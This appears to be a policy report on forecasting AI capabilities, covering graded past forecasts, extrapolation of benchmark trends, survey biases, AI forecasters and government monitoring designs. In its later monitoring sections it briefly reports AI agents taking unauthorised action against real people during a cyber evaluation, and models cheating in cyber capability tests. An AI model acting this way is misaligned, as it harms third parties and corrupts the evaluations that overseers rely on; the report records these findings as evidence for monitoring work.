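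AI Futures Project's *Grading AI 2027’s 2025 Predictions* (February 2026) estimated that AI progress was moving at about 65% of the pace predicted in the AI 2027 scenario. OpenAI's revenue was slightly ahead of the scenario, at about $20 billion compared with a predicted $18 billion. Coding was behind, with a best score on SWE-bench Verified of 74.5% in mid-2025 compared with a predicted 85%. The 65% figure is an average over categories. Averaging over the 15 individual predictions gives 75%, but seven of those were about computing power.

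In August the AI Futures Project raised its estimate to 70–90%. Some of the improvement may come from a change of method, because the project had dropped old predictions, including those for mid-2025 benchmark scores, which had risen more slowly than predicted. Two of the scenario's predictions clearly hadn't come true. China had not merged its AI projects under state direction, and the public was much less concerned about AI than the project had expected.

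On 10 November, Lifland, Halstead and colleagues (2026) used METR's study of Anthropic to estimate, in *Q3.5 Timelines Update*, that AI was making AI progress 1.7 times as fast as it would otherwise be. On this measure, reality was about five months ahead of the scenario. Less than three months earlier, the probability of this was below 4% even in their most aggressive model.

That is a big change from February, when the same category scored lowest, at 17%. One of the scenario's authors wrote in a reply on the blog Second Thoughts that the score was low mostly because they had changed their minds about how much AI was already helping in early 2025. So a revised estimate of the past can change a grade substantially. The November result also depends on a single company, and METR's range for the total speedup is 1.3 to 3. The three grades are therefore poor evidence of a steady climb from 65%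 to more than 100%.

The date of grading can matter as much as the method. *Situational awareness a two year scorecard* (2026) grades essays that Leopold Aschenbrenner, a former OpenAI researcher, published in 2024. In spring 2026 it judged AI revenue to be well behind his sketch of about $100 billion a year, with the most generous estimate at about $60 billion. By July, OpenAI and Anthropic had reached $100 billion combined, though neither had alone.

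Company leaders have the worst reputation as forecasters, and a simple count supports it. AI Forecast Ledger's *Every AI forecast, graded against reality* (2026), a website that tracks prominent public claims, had settled five by September 2026, and only one had come true. The correct claim was that AI would win olympiad gold by 2025, which the superforecasters had given a 2.3% chance. The failures included three predictions for the end of 2025: Anthropic's Dario Amodei said AI would write 90% of code, Elon Musk said it would be smarter than any human, and OpenAI's Sam Altman said agents would join the workforce.

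Todd's verdict on the company leaders is kinder than the Ledger's. He finds that over the previous 18 months, superforecasters and the public underestimated progress most, experts underestimated it less, and company leaders were slightly too optimistic. In his view, anyone who assumed that what the leaders promised in 6 months would take 6 to 18 months would have done well. The two verdicts are compatible, because a forecast that comes true a year late counts as a miss on the Ledger but as a small error for Todd. Neither is based on a complete list of what the leaders said, which matters because a leader who makes many claims will get some right, and people remember the ones that suit their argument.

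Vague claims leave the grader a lot of freedom. The Ledger counts Altman's claim about agents joining the workforce in 2025 as a miss. The AI Futures Project graded its own similar claim, that AIs would "function more like employees" in 2025, as fairly accurate.

The boldest predictions by heads of AI companies cannot be scored yet. Murphy and colleagues note that these leaders gave dates between 2026 and 2029 for human-level or superhuman AI, while most of the LEAP experts expected it later.

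### Predictions that were too fast

For decades, AI forecasters usually erred by expecting too much. The Archive of Incorrect AI Predictions (2026), an anonymous online catalogue, quotes several of the field's founders. In 1958 Herbert Simon and Allen Newell predicted that a computer would be world chess champion within ten years, but it took 39. In 1965 Simon expected machines to be able to do "any work a man can do" within twenty years. Marvin Minsky said in 1970 that a machine with the general intelligence of an average person was three to eight years away. In 1988 the roboticist Hans Moravec was confident that humanlike computers would exist by around 2010.

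The Archive collects only failures, so it can't show how often the pioneers were wrong. It also includes few underestimates of AI progress, because people who think AI will never do something rarely give a date to catalogue. But the pioneers were leading researchers, and their errors of several decades about general intelligence are as large as the recent ones about mathematics. Unlike today's forecasters, they had no long record of test scores to extrapolate from.

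More recent failures mostly concern jobs and the physical world. In 2016 the neural network pioneer Geoffrey Hinton said that people should stop training radiologists because AI would do better than them within five years. The AI Forecast Ledger marks this as a miss. In April 2019 Musk said that Tesla would have more than a million robotaxis on the road the following year, but at the end of 2020 it had none. Driverless taxis now exist, and the median LEAP expert expects them to provide 20% of US ride-hailing trips by 2030, so his forecast is proving very late rather than simply false. The 2016 survey also gave robots an even chance of folding laundry as well as people within five and a half years, and they did not manage it in that time.

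Whether forecasts about radiology and driverless cars came true depended on more than a capable model. Radiologists do more than read scans. Driverless cars have to handle rare situations safely, and regulators have to allow them on the road. An AI system can set a benchmark record with an 80% success rate, but that rate is too low for driving.

Forecasts about society are more mixed. Todd and most others correctly expected no large effect on economic growth or employment by now. Forecasters underestimated both revenue and use. Todd reports that most LEAP forecasters expected AI to assist with 4% of work by the end of 2025, but the figure was 5.7%. Yet the 2025 survey, Cotra and *AI 2027* all overestimated how much the public would come to care about AI, which seems to be a problem for a government that wants to know when voters will demand action.

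### How far the choice of questions explains the pattern

The recent record leans towards forecasts that were too slow, partly because of when people scored them. If an event forecast for 2030 happens in 2026, people can already show that the forecast was too slow, but they can't show that a forecast for 2030 was too fast until 2030. Suppose a well-calibrated forecaster gives each of ten events a 20% chance of happening by the end of 2026 and a 50% chance by 2030. On average, two will have happened by the end of 2026. A scorer who looks only at events that have already happened will find that they all came before the forecaster's median date, and might conclude that the forecaster is always too slow.

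This affects several of the most striking results, including LEAP's forecasts for 2030 on FrontierMath and hard programming problems. The tournament's olympiad question probably had the same flaw, because it asked in what year AI would win and would still be open if AI had not yet won.

Questions with a fixed date that has now passed are a fairer test. On the 2025 survey's five benchmarks of this kind, the median forecast was almost exactly right on two, too low on two and too high on one. These forecasts leaned slightly towards underestimating progress, even though the group expected unusually fast progress. Forecasts for the tournament's three ordinary benchmarks leaned much further in the same direction.

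A forecast can depend more on the wording of the question than on the state of AI. Sarma and colleagues describe a survey that asked researchers two similar-sounding questions, one about machines able to do most professions as well as a typical person and the other about the full automation of labour. The median dates differed by more than 69 years. The way of asking for a probability also changes the answer. In the 2016 survey, researchers asked when human-level AI would have a 50% chance gave a median of 40 years, but those asked how likely it was in 40 years' time said 30%. An error of 28 years in the median date for a mathematics problem is very large, but a different question might also have moved that date by decades.

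### Whether the wrong people answered

Sarma and colleagues warn that surveys of AI researchers may attract those most optimistic about their field. If so, a fully representative survey would have given even later dates and a larger error on mathematics, so this selection can't explain why the forecasts were too slow. The 2025 survey had an even more enthusiastic group, and its record on revenue was still poor.

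Picking forecasters by their general views doesn't help much either. In the 2025 survey, forecasters who expected human-level machines by 2030 predicted higher benchmark scores than the rest but weren't more accurate. Murphy and colleagues found no systematic differences between LEAP's computer scientists, economists, industry staff and policy researchers.

Superforecasters were clearly slower than experts in 2022, but this has changed. In the LEAP survey of April and May 2026, the median superforecaster expected AI to complete 8-hour software tasks with 80% success by 2028, compared with 2030 for the median expert and 2037 for the median member of the public. Over the previous nine months, superforecasters had also raised their estimates of AI's eventual impact about twice as much as experts had. A government that had stopped consulting superforecasters because of the 2022 results would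 have missed the forecasts of the group that was adjusting faster.

### Many errors, but few independent ones

The tournament's four AI results look like overwhelming evidence against the superforecasters. If the four outcomes had been independent, the superforecasters' probabilities would imply a chance of about 1 in 32,000 that all four would happen, and the experts' probabilities a chance of about 1 in 500.

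But the outcomes weren't independent. Progress in language models raised scores on all of these tests together, so a forecaster who underestimated that progress would get all of them wrong. In the extreme case, where the four outcomes always occur together, the chance of all four equals the lowest of their separate probabilities. That is 2.3% for the superforecasters, or about 1 in 43, and 8.6% for the experts, or about 1 in 12. The true chance is between the figure that assumes independence and this one, probably nearer this one.

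Adding questions helps little when their forecast errors are strongly correlated. By a standard formula, k questions whose errors all have a pairwise correlation of r contain about as much information as k/(1 + (k − 1)r) independent questions. With r = 0.8, both four questions and twenty are worth about 1.2 independent ones. Nobody has measured r for these forecasts, but it is likely to be high, since models that do well on one benchmark usually do well on the others.

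Forecasts from different years are better evidence, because people had a chance to learn in between. The tournament's participants answered before ChatGPT came out, and language models then improved faster than they expected. The AI researchers of December 2024 and the first LEAP panels of 2025 underestimated how far reasoning models would get in mathematics. In spring 2026 the LEAP panel knew about both surprises and still forecast a time horizon that a model had nearly reached before the survey closed. The OECD panel that in 2021 expected AI to master adult literacy and numeracy tests by 2026 was right, but AI probably mastered them earlier than that.

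That makes about three separate surprises, all in the same direction. Suppose a group of forecasters is equally likely to be unbiased or biased toward underestimating progress. An unbiased group underestimates progress half the time, and a biased group does so 80% of the time. After three independent underestimates, the probability that the group is biased rises from 50% to about 80%. Treating ten related benchmark results as independent would raise it to 99%, which is far too high.

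The 80% figure applies only to the kinds of question it is based on, which are about mathematics and software and have results that someone can check. If anything, the record on robots suggests the opposite.

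## Making a forecast that a policymaker can use

A government can forecast what AI will be able to do by extending a trend, surveying experts, asking a panel of practised forecasters, building a causal model or writing scenarios. None of these methods has a good enough record on AI to use alone, but they go wrong in different ways, and some of the errors are avoidable.

### Five methods

Extending a trend is the easiest method when good measurements exist. It has worked fairly well for predicting when AI will forecast as accurately as people. In October 2025, the Forecasting Research Institute's *How well can large language models predict the future?* gave the best language model a Brier score of 0.101 on ForecastBench, the institute's forecasting test, compared with 0.081 for superforecasters. Models were improving by about 0.016 a year. By extending this trend, the institute predicted that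 they would match superforecasters in late 2026, with a 95% range from December 2025 to January 2028. By July 2026, according to the institute's *AI models have likely reached parity with superforecasters on ForecastBench*, several systems were statistically indistinguishable from superforecasters.

People surveyed about the same benchmark gave later dates. Good Judgment's *What Superforecasters Actually Said About ForecastBench* quotes a survey published in February 2026, in which the median superforecaster expected AI to beat the benchmark by 2028, the median expert by 2030 and the median member of the public by 2033. This comparison makes the trend line look a little better than it was, because beating superforecasters is harder than matching them and the systems that caught up could use extra tools.

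A survey of experts can cover abilities that nobody has measured yet, but it takes months and most of the experts asked don't respond. Panels suit precise questions that will have an answer within a few years. Alexander (2026) says in *The AI Forecasting Agenda* that hiring a team of superforecasters costs thousands of dollars and takes weeks. Prediction markets are free to consult, but they cover few of the questions a ministry would ask.

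A causal model breaks progress into parts, so policymakers can use it to estimate what would happen if one part changed, which they can't do with a trend line. Suppose a company's training compute grows threefold a year and its methods become six times as efficient, so its effective compute grows 18-fold. If a chip shortage stopped the growth in training compute, effective compute would grow only sixfold a year. If capability rises with the logarithm of effective compute, progress would slow to ln 6/ln 18, or about 62% of its old pace. This estimate depends on the model's assumptions, and the model leaves out the compute that researchers need to find better methods. Sarma and colleagues want independent teams to stress-test influential models of this kind, as happens with climate models.

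Scenarios are most useful when nobody can give a trustworthy probability. Sarma and colleagues point out that defence planners prepare for an attack without first agreeing on how likely it is. A scenario can show a government which powers or staff it would lack, but readers often mistake it for a central forecast. As Todd notes, *AI 2027* described the path its authors thought was the single most likely, which was faster than their median. Their median was later because progress could be delayed by decades but could not arrive earlier than today.

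| Method | Useful range | Cost | Best use |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Trend extrapolation | Months to about 2 years | Hours, once the data exist | Test scores, time horizons, revenue |
| Expert survey | 1 to 5 years | Months of organising | Abilities without a good test |
| Forecasting panel | Months to about 3 years | Weeks and thousands of dollars | Precise questions, especially about laws and deployment |
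| Causal model | 2 to 10 years | Months of specialist work | The effect of a policy or a shortage |
| Scenarios | Any | Days to weeks | Gaps in existing plans |

The ranges are rough, and they shrink when AI progress speeds up.

### One extrapolation, worked in full

The mathematics benchmark FrontierMath shows how much an extrapolation can depend on a choice that looks minor. The best score was 2% when AI Digest's survey for 2025 opened and 40.7% at the end of 2025. Suppose an official in January 2026 wants a forecast for the end of 2026.

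The simplest method is to add the same number of percentage points again. The score rose by 38.7 points, so the forecast is 40.7 + 38.7, or about 79%.

The log-odds method repeats the change in log-odds, which amounts to multiplying the odds by the same factor again:

1. A score of 2% has odds of 0.02/0.98 = 0.0204, and 40.7% has odds of 0.407/0.593 = 0.686.
2. The odds rose by a factor of 0.686/0.0204 = 33.6.
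3. Another rise of the same size gives odds of 0.686 × 33.6 = 23.1.
4. Odds of 23.1 correspond to a score of 23.1/24.1, or about 96%.

In log-odds, the score went from −3.89 to −0.38, a rise of 3.52, and the same rise again gives 3.14.

Log-odds are preferable because they can't produce a forecast score above 100% and they treat early progress more sensibly. Todd says some of his forecasts were too low because he didn't appreciate that a rise from 2% to 4% is about the same size as one from 10% to 20%, not one from 10% to 12%.

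But OpenAI had announced a score of 24% for its o3 model in December 2024, before the year began. Starting from 24%, the log-odds method gives a forecast of only 60%.

| Starting score | Rise in log-odds to 40.7% | Log-odds forecast for the end of 2026 | Straight-line forecast |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 1% | 4.22 | 98% | 80% |
| 2% | 3.52 | 96% | 79% |
| 4% | 2.80 | 92% | 77% |
| 24% | 0.78 | 60% | 57% |

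Small errors in a low starting score matter little, but starting from 24% instead of 2% matters a great deal, because about 78% of the rise in log-odds came from the single jump to o3. An official who started from 2% was in effect predicting that 2026 would bring another jump that large on top of another year of ordinary progress, while one who started from 24% was predicting only the ordinary progress. Arithmetic alone doesn't determine which is right, so the forecaster has to judge how often such jumps happen.

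Going by dates, 24% was the correct baseline, but it gave the worse forecast. The best score had reached 94% by September 2026. By then, the line starting at 2% would have reached about 91%, and the line starting at 24% about 55%.

This success is weak evidence for the method. The table contains eight forecasts between 57% and 98%, so one of them was likely to be close to almost any high score. A score near 100% is also easy to forecast closely. If the log-odds had risen twice as fast, the forecast would have been 99.9%, only four percentage points higher.

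The test also changed between the two scores. Epoch AI's *FrontierMath Tiers 1-3 (v2)* describes an update on 12 June 2026 that fixed errors in 42% of the problems. The 40.7% comes from the old version and the 94% from the new one, so they aren't directly comparable. If even a tenth of those errors caused correct answers to be marked wrong, the highest possible score on the old version was about 96%. On that version, GPT-5.4 Pro solved 52% of the problems whose solutions OpenAI had access to and 42% of the others, or about 50% overall, according to Epoch AI's *GPT-5.4 set a new record on FrontierMath*. Some of the later rise to 94% may therefore have come from the corrections.

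As a second check, the best score on the coding benchmark SWE-bench Verified rose from 55% to 80.9% during 2025. Repeating that change in log-odds gives a forecast of 94% for the end of 2026, while a straight line gives an impossible 107%. Claude Mythos Preview had already scored 93.9% by spring 2026. Here too, counting o3 raises the starting score, to 71.7%, and lowers the log-odds forecast to 88%. The older baseline, without o3, did better on both tests, though progress was faster than even that baseline implied. The two results are not independent, because the same new models raised both scores.

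A better extrapolation would use several years of data and, where possible, a capability index, which has no fixed ceiling and depends less on any one test. The analyst should also try the method on past years, using a rule written down beforehand to choose the baseline.

Extrapolation is hardest when a test is new. For *FrontierMath Erdős*, Adamczewski and Bloom selected 68 problems associated with the mathematician Paul Erdős that were still open in August 2026, and gave five AI systems a budget of $300 per problem. GPT-6 Astra solved two problems (3%), and the others solved none. Multiplying the odds of success can't produce a forecast from a score of zero, because the result is always zero, and Astra's two solutions could easily have been one or four. For now, the test can show an official that open problems remain hard for AI systems on a small budget, but not when that will change.

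### Correcting expert judgement

Experts often start from outdated facts. Alexander describes in *Through a Glass Darkly* how AI Impacts repeated its 2016 survey in 2022 with the same wording, so respondents had to forecast some milestones that AI had already reached. A poker program had beaten top players in 2019, but the 2022 respondents expected this to happen in 2027. ChatGPT came out three months after the survey and met five more milestones that the respondents had expected to take four to ten years.

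Survey organisers sometimes give respondents outdated facts. In the survey for 2025, some respondents worked from the 55% score on SWE-bench Verified although o3 had already done much better. Epoch AI thinks this was probably because the organisers updated the reference scores several weeks after the survey opened. Organisers should print the latest result next to each question, with its date and source, and ask respondents again if a model beats that result while the survey is open. They should also state the highest possible score, since a few respondents predicted scores on RE-Bench, a test of machine-learning research, above its theoretical maximum of about 1.82. Including one or two milestones that AI has already reached would show which respondents are out of date.

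Another common error is to expect progress to fall back towards an older, slower trend, as Todd did in his early forecasts. He says he corrected this by the end of 2025, and his forecasts then improved. A number halfway between two trends may describe an outcome nobody expects. In the FrontierMath example, an expert who thought the two log-odds lines equally likely might have answered 78%. An official watching for a score of 90% would have concluded that it probably wouldn't happen, although the expert gave it about an even chance. It is better to show experts both lines, ask how likely each is to hold, and report the two outcomes separately.

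Some experts forecast without using a trend. Respondents underestimated progress on the hacking benchmark Cybench by 20 points, partly because some argued that the tasks were hard without working out what score this implied. Others thought that companies would avoid publishing high hacking scores. Organisers could ask everyone to start from the trend, then explain and quantify each departure from it.

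Answers also depend on wording. In 2016, AI Impacts asked when unaided machines would do every task better and more cheaply than people, and the median answer was 2061. When it asked about every occupation instead of every task, the median was 2138, 77 years later, although the survey's own organiser treated these as two ways of asking the same thing. The later survey that Sarma and colleagues cite had a similar gap. Alexander thinks this happened because most respondents had no settled view and made one up on the spot.

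He also suspects that people choose a number of years that sounds reasonable, such as "about ten years", whatever the current date. Between 2016 and 2022, the expected date for the median milestone moved three years later, half as far as it would have moved if respondents had kept giving the same number of years.

A survey of forecasters should ask about an observable result on a named test, and give random halves of the group different versions of the question. One half could estimate when the result will occur, and the other the probability that it will occur by a fixed date. If the two halves disagree, the forecast's range should include both answers. People who answered in an earlier round should see their old answers and say what has changed since.

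Finally, respondents select themselves. Only 17% of the researchers whom AI Impacts approached in 2022 replied. In the 2025 survey, three-quarters of respondents gave more than a 10% chance that machines better than people at every task would lead to an extremely bad outcome, such as human extinction. Organisers can reduce the bias from self-selection by drawing a random sample from a list, paying people to answer, and reweighting the replies.

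For example, suppose half the respondents expect such machines by 2030, but only a fifth of the field does. If those respondents predict a score of 50% on average and the others predict 35%, the raw average is 42.5% and the reweighted average is 38%. Reweighting makes the survey more representative but not necessarily more accurate.

### Whom to ask, and what pooling gains

Domain experts were more accurate than superforecasters on AI questions in the 2022 tournament, but superforecasters have since adjusted their forecasts faster, so it would be a mistake to give either group's forecasts a permanent weight.

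Domain experts should get more weight when the answer depends on technical facts that outsiders are unlikely to know, such as whether a benchmark is flawed or a new training method works at scale. This applies only to experts who use current systems, as the 2022 survey shows. Superforecasters should get more weight on whether a parliament will pass a law or hospitals will buy a product. Many policy questions involve both technical and institutional uncertainty, and an official can split them into separate questions for each group. For example, experts might give an 80% chance that AI will be able to read a certain type of scan reliably by 2028, and superforecasters might give a 30% chance that regulators will approve such a system by then if it exists. The chance of a reliable, approved system by 2028 would then be 0.8 × 0.3 = 24%.

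Averaging forecasts helps when people make different mistakes. Suppose three forecasters give an event chances of 10%, 30% and 80%, and it happens. Their Brier scores (lower is better) are 0.81, 0.49 and 0.04, an average of 0.447. Their average forecast is 40%, which scores 0.36. The improvement of 0.087 equals the variance of the three forecasts, which is their average squared distance from their mean. If all three had said 40%, averaging would not have improved the score. This is why a large panel can't correct an error its members share, such as the belief that AI was decades away from solving major mathematics problems.

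The quality of the forecasters in a pool also matters. In spring 2026, the forecasting platform Metaculus tested teams of AI forecasters of different sizes. On a scale where zero means equal to a team of Metaculus's best human forecasters, the top AI system alone scored −4.51. Teams of two to ten scored around −2, and teams of 30 or more did clearly worse. Officials should therefore pool a few strong forecasters who reason differently, rather than everyone willing to answer.

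### How well AI systems forecast

Metaculus compares people with AI in a series of tournaments called FutureEval. Ten of its best human forecasters, whom it calls Pros, answer the same questions as automated AI forecasters, or bots, which can't see the Pros' answers. The questions are about future events, such as how many cars Tesla will deliver in a quarter.

In the second quarter of 2025, the top bots scored 20 points per question below the human Pros. In spring 2026 they were 1.25 points behind on 99 questions, with a 95% range from 4.87 behind to 2.37 ahead. Wilson (2026), in *FutureEval Summer 2026 Results*, reports that the gap shrank to 0.26 points in the summer, far too small to show that the Pros were better. Pros still took the top four individual places that summer and six of the top ten, down from nine in the spring.

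de Neufville (2026), in *Tetlock Among the Machines*, noted in August that AI systems held five of the top ten places in another Metaculus competition, which is open to the public. He had written a year earlier that language models couldn't compete with the best human forecasters, and has changed his mind. He also works with a company that builds AI forecasters.

The ForecastBench result is more disputed. Good Judgment's *Not So Fast* objects that the Forecasting Research Institute compares new AI systems with superforecasts it collected in 2024. Good Judgment has an interest in the result because it sells human forecasts, but the institute lists the same weakness and planned to collect new human forecasts in autumn 2026.

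*The Copier Line* (Dominus, 2026) raises a more serious problem, which is that ForecastBench gives forecasters the current market price for about half of its questions, those taken from prediction markets and similar platforms. None of the 527 entrants reliably beat that price after a correction for the number of tests, and neither did the superforecasters' median. An AI system could therefore do well on these questions by staying close to the market price. A ministry that writes its own question usually has no market price to copy, so FutureEval is probably a better guide to how well AI would answer it.

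AI forecasters are weakest on two kinds of question that matter a lot for AI policy. The first is AI progress. Alexander reports that in the summer of 2026, leading human and AI forecasters gave AI only a 5% chance of solving a Millennium Prize Problem that year. Todd dates the solution to September, which gives that forecast a Brier score of 0.90.

AI systems also do poorly on conditional questions, such as how likely an event is if a government adopts a certain rule. When the Forecasting Research Institute tested this around November 2025, AI systems did significantly worse than on ordinary questions. Even a good conditional forecast may not show what the rule would do. Governments are more likely to restrict AI when incidents are rising, so a forecast could correctly link a rule to more incidents even if the rule prevents some. An AI system could in principle estimate the rule's effect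 by working through many combinations of circumstances, but nobody has shown how well this works.

Even so, AI forecasters could help keep forecasts current. Metaculus found that the makers of the most successful bots in autumn 2025 spent about $1.40 a question. At that price, an agency could update 50 questions every week for about $3,600 a year. If a forecast moved by more than ten points, an official could read the bot's reasoning and decide whether to reconvene the human panel. When the agency changes to a new model, it should run both models on the same day, or it could attribute a shift in the forecast to new events when the new model caused it.

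The agency also has to test its bots on events that haven't happened yet, because models can't reliably ignore past outcomes that were in their training data, and online searches may reveal others. It should score questions about AI progress separately, since a bot that forecasts elections and prices well may not forecast AI progress well. For now, the agency should present a bot's forecast of AI capability alongside a trend line and a human expert's forecast.

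### Writing the forecast down

Sarma and colleagues argue that officials have made little use of forecasts partly because they can't tell from a 20% chance of an event whether any action would change it. A usable forecast therefore starts from the decision it is meant to inform. In this example, a government is considering safeguards for models that can independently do software work that would take a person a month, or about 160 hours.

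GPT-6 Astra could apparently finish 40-hour tasks in September 2026, so a 160-hour horizon is two doublings away. Both the starting point and the doubling time are uncertain, so the table shows when models would reach 160 hours under different assumptions.

| Time horizon in September 2026 | Doubling every 2 months | Every 4 months | Every 7 months |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 20 hours | March 2027 | September 2027 | June 2028 |
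| 40 hours | January 2027 | May 2027 | November 2027 |
| 80 hours | November 2026 | January 2027 | April 2027 |

The earliest and latest dates each need two unlikely assumptions at once. Without them, the range is January to November 2027. It makes sense to extend the later end to March 2028, because every date in the table assumes that a steady trend continues. The probability attached to the range is a judgement, and a panel could reasonably choose a different one. The forecast might read:

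> As of 5 December 2026, we expect a publicly released AI model to be able to succeed half the time on software tasks that take a skilled person 160 hours and have results a computer can check. Our median date for this is May 2027, with an 80% chance that it happens between January 2027 and March 2028. We assume that the best model could do 40-hour tasks in September 2026, that task length doubles about every 4 months, and that companies keep releasing their best models. If no released model can do 70-hour tasks by the end of March 2027, we will move the median to November 2027. We will also review the forecast if an evaluator corrects the 40-hour figure or a company stops releasing its best models. We are not forecasting performance on open-ended work or how many people will use such a model.

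The 70-hour figure comes from the slowest trend in the table. A 40-hour horizon in September that doubles every 7 months would reach about 72 hours by March. Choosing the figure in advance makes it harder for the forecasters to explain away a slow result. They should keep all old versions of the forecast so that someone can score them.

This forecast can help the government choose between rules. If the government starts an 18-month rulemaking process in January 2027, the rule will take effect in July 2028, and there is a more than 90% chance that models will have reached 160 hours before then. The government could instead pass a law in advance that requires safeguards two months after a model reaches 80 hours. Going from 80 to 160 hours would take models about 4 months at the central pace and 2 months at the fastest, so even at the fastest pace the safeguards would arrive just in time, provided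 that somebody tests the model on the day it comes out.

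## Choosing between the two approaches, or combining them

The forecast about 160-hour software tasks depends on someone measuring time horizons every few months. A similar forecast about robots in care homes would have to start from expert judgement, because there are few test results to extrapolate from. Governments face both kinds of question, and the two approaches go wrong in different ways.

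| | Top-down assessment | Bottom-up monitoring |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Delay | Months to years | Days to weeks, once a test exists |
| Coverage | Every ability in the framework, tested or not | Only abilities that somebody tests |
| Cost | Experts' time, in bursts | Permanent staff, computing power and new tests |
| Comparability over time | Levels stay fixed, but a new panel may read them differently | Precise, if testers rerun old models when a test changes |
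| Ease of understanding | High | Low without a human comparison |
| Openness to manipulation | Choice of experts, impressive demonstrations, pressure on the wording | Training aimed at the test, selective reporting, cheating by models |

METR usually needs a week or two to test a model, while the OECD's ratings were seven months old on the day they came out. Expert panels on policy can be slower still. *Governing rapid technological change* (Ojanen, Anttila and colleagues, 2025) describes a two-round survey on European AI governance from mid-2024. Of the 203 experts invited, 29 responded. By the time the paper came out, the European Commission had proposed loosening some of its digital rules. Academic publishing probably caused much of the delay, and a ministry with its own panel could skip that step.

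A standing test team costs more than a panel. According to ABC News' *Staff at the US center for AI safety are reporting to the White House* (2026), the US government's centre for testing AI gets $10 million a year, about an eighth of its British counterpart's budget. That implies roughly $80 million for the British centre, the AI Security Institute (AISI), although AISI also does a lot of safety research that a tracking unit wouldn't need. Testing is also riskier than holding meetings. AISI's *Updates on AISI's work* disclose that during a routine cyber evaluation in 2026, AI agents took sustained, unauthorised action against real people and organisations. AISI has since tightened the security of its tests.

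Comparisons over time are difficult under either approach. The OECD's levels will read the same in 2030, but its experts rated AI lower on numeracy in 2021 than in 2016, although AI had clearly not got worse. Test scores are more precise, but the AI Security Institute found that raising the cap on an agent's computing power changes both the score and how fast the frontier appears to move, so a trend line can depend on a setting that most readers never see.

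A human comparison makes scores much easier to understand. In the AI Security Institute's *Frontier AI Trends Report*, people with PhDs or similar experience scored 38% on a set of more than 280 open-ended biology questions. The best models of 2025 beat that score by about 60%, which implies a score of roughly 61%. A minister who knows nothing about the questions can still understand that the models scored well above biologists with PhDs.

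Both approaches can be manipulated. The AI Security Institute reported in July 2026 that it had found models cheating in all of its cyber capability evaluations. An expert panel avoids this problem, but whoever picks the experts can influence its answer. Outsiders can check published test results more easily than a panel's judgement.

### Mathematics, from November 2024 to November 2026

The OECD has no scale for mathematics, so a science minister in late 2024 would probably have looked at its problem-solving scale. On that scale, experts rated the best AI 2 out of 5 and language models 1. The table shows what a running record would have contained over the next two years, and how much warning each entry gave before AI first solved a Millennium Prize Problem.

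| Date | Entry in the record | Warning |
| --- | --- | --- |
| November 2024 | About 2% on FrontierMath | 22 months |
| December 2024 | About 25% on FrontierMath | 21 months |
| July 2025 | Gold-medal level at the olympiad | 14 months |
| December 2025 | 40.7% on FrontierMath | 9 months |
| September 2026 | 94% on the corrected FrontierMath, and the first Millennium Prize Problem | None |
| November 2026 | Proof of the Riemann hypothesis | |

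A minister who relied on the 2024 rating would have had no reason to reconsider research funding or university teaching during those two years. One who watched the record could have started a review after OpenAI announced o3's score in December 2024, which would have left enough time to make a rule that takes 18 months, whereas starting after the olympiad would not have.

Part of the problem was the rating's age, which the OECD could have fixed by asking its experts again. But a new panel in July 2025 might well have given another 2. The OECD illustrated the midpoint of the scale with AI that detects a pandemic and finds a treatment for it, and an olympiad medal falls far short of that. The levels were too far apart to show a change that mattered a great deal to mathematicians.

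The record also had a serious gap. All the scores before September 2026 came from problems with known answers, so they didn't directly measure whether AI could solve problems that people had failed to solve. Forecasters who could see the early scores still thought a Millennium Prize solution by 2027 was unlikely. A minister could have learned from the record that something was changing fast, but not how far it would go.

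### Robots and social skills

The best score on Epoch AI's index rose by about 20 points in the year to November 2026. A social care minister can learn almost nothing about robots from that rise, because the benchmarks behind the index lean towards mathematics and reasoning. The OECD's manipulation scale is more useful here, because the minister can ask a care-home manager whether a resident's bedroom is more like the tidy, controlled space of level 2 or the cluttered, changing space of level 3.

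Most existing figures on AI and social skills don't measure the skills themselves. The AI Security Institute reports that more than one in three people in the UK have turned to AI to socialise or for emotional support, but this measures adoption. It has also studied how well models persuade people, but persuasion is only one social skill. Neither result shows whether an AI system could calm a frightened patient or notice that a pupil is being bullied. A panel can at least give the minister a reasoned opinion on such questions, or say that the answer isn't known.

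However, it is hard to tell when a rating of this kind has gone out of date. In mathematics, a steady supply of new test scores made the 2024 rating look wrong. Robotics has no comparable supply of results, so we can't tell whether its ratings, which are now two years old, are still right.

Governments can reduce this problem by asking experts more often and by paying for tests or competitions, as Whittlestone and Clark suggest. The OECD planned a workshop in 2026 to pick the levels on its scales that most need new tests or competitions, with development starting in 2027. Results are therefore unlikely before 2028, and until then governments will have to rely mostly on expert judgement.

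### If a government could have only one

A fixed framework makes gaps visible. If the report has a line for social interaction, somebody has to fill it in or admit that it is blank, whereas a collection of test scores doesn't show what was left untested. The framework also stops companies from deciding what gets assessed by publicising the tests their models do well on. Many decisions may not need this month's score. The experts surveyed by Ojanen and colleagues largely agreed that whether AI rules last will depend more on putting them into practice and enforcing them than on their technical details.

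But enforcement often needs up-to-date scores. An official can't apply a rule for models that can break into company networks unless they know which models can do it.

With bottom-up monitoring, a government can see when to call in the experts and can compare trends. In Whittlestone and Clark's example, AI for attacking computer systems improves faster than AI for defending them, and a government could respond by supporting defence. A panel that rates one ability at a time, every few years, would probably miss the difference.

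Test results need expert interpretation. The AI Security Institute found that non-experts who used AI had 4.7 times the odds of writing a workable plan for producing a virus in the laboratory, compared with people who had only the internet. But in the trial with 153 novices, AI made no significant difference to how many completed the core laboratory tasks. Both results can be right, because writing a plan and carrying it out take different skills. An official would worry too much about what novices could do in 2025 after seeing only the first result, and might worry too little after seeing only the second, so someone who understands laboratory work has to explain how they fit together.

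Bottom-up monitoring is better for security questions, where good tests exist and a delay of a few months matters. A framework with expert ratings is better for long-term questions about schools or care work. A small country that can afford only one should probably pay for experts, because Epoch AI, METR and AISI already publish many test results, but nobody else will work out what those results mean for that country's decisions.

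### A combined design

Most governments could afford a modest version of both. They would use the framework to set the questions and test results to answer as many as possible. About 15 questions is reasonable, each tied to a decision a department faces. The wording should stay the same for three years so that answers are comparable, but departments should be able to add a question at any time. Otherwise a new danger could go untracked, as hacking would under the OECD's nine scales.

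| Question | Main evidence | Trigger for an early review |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Can AI break into a well-defended company network without help? | Simulated networks | The first completed attack |
| Can AI solve mathematical problems that researchers can't? | Proofs that a computer has checked | A solution to any problem on a list fixed in advance |
| Can a robot work safely in a cluttered room with people in it? | Expert survey and competitions | Most of the panel moves its rating up a level |

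The OECD has planned something similar for its own scales. It wants to link benchmarks to particular levels, keep a repository of results, and have its network of researchers check each update. It also wants expert groups to study research plans for signs of coming breakthroughs. A national version would need more specific questions and a much faster schedule.

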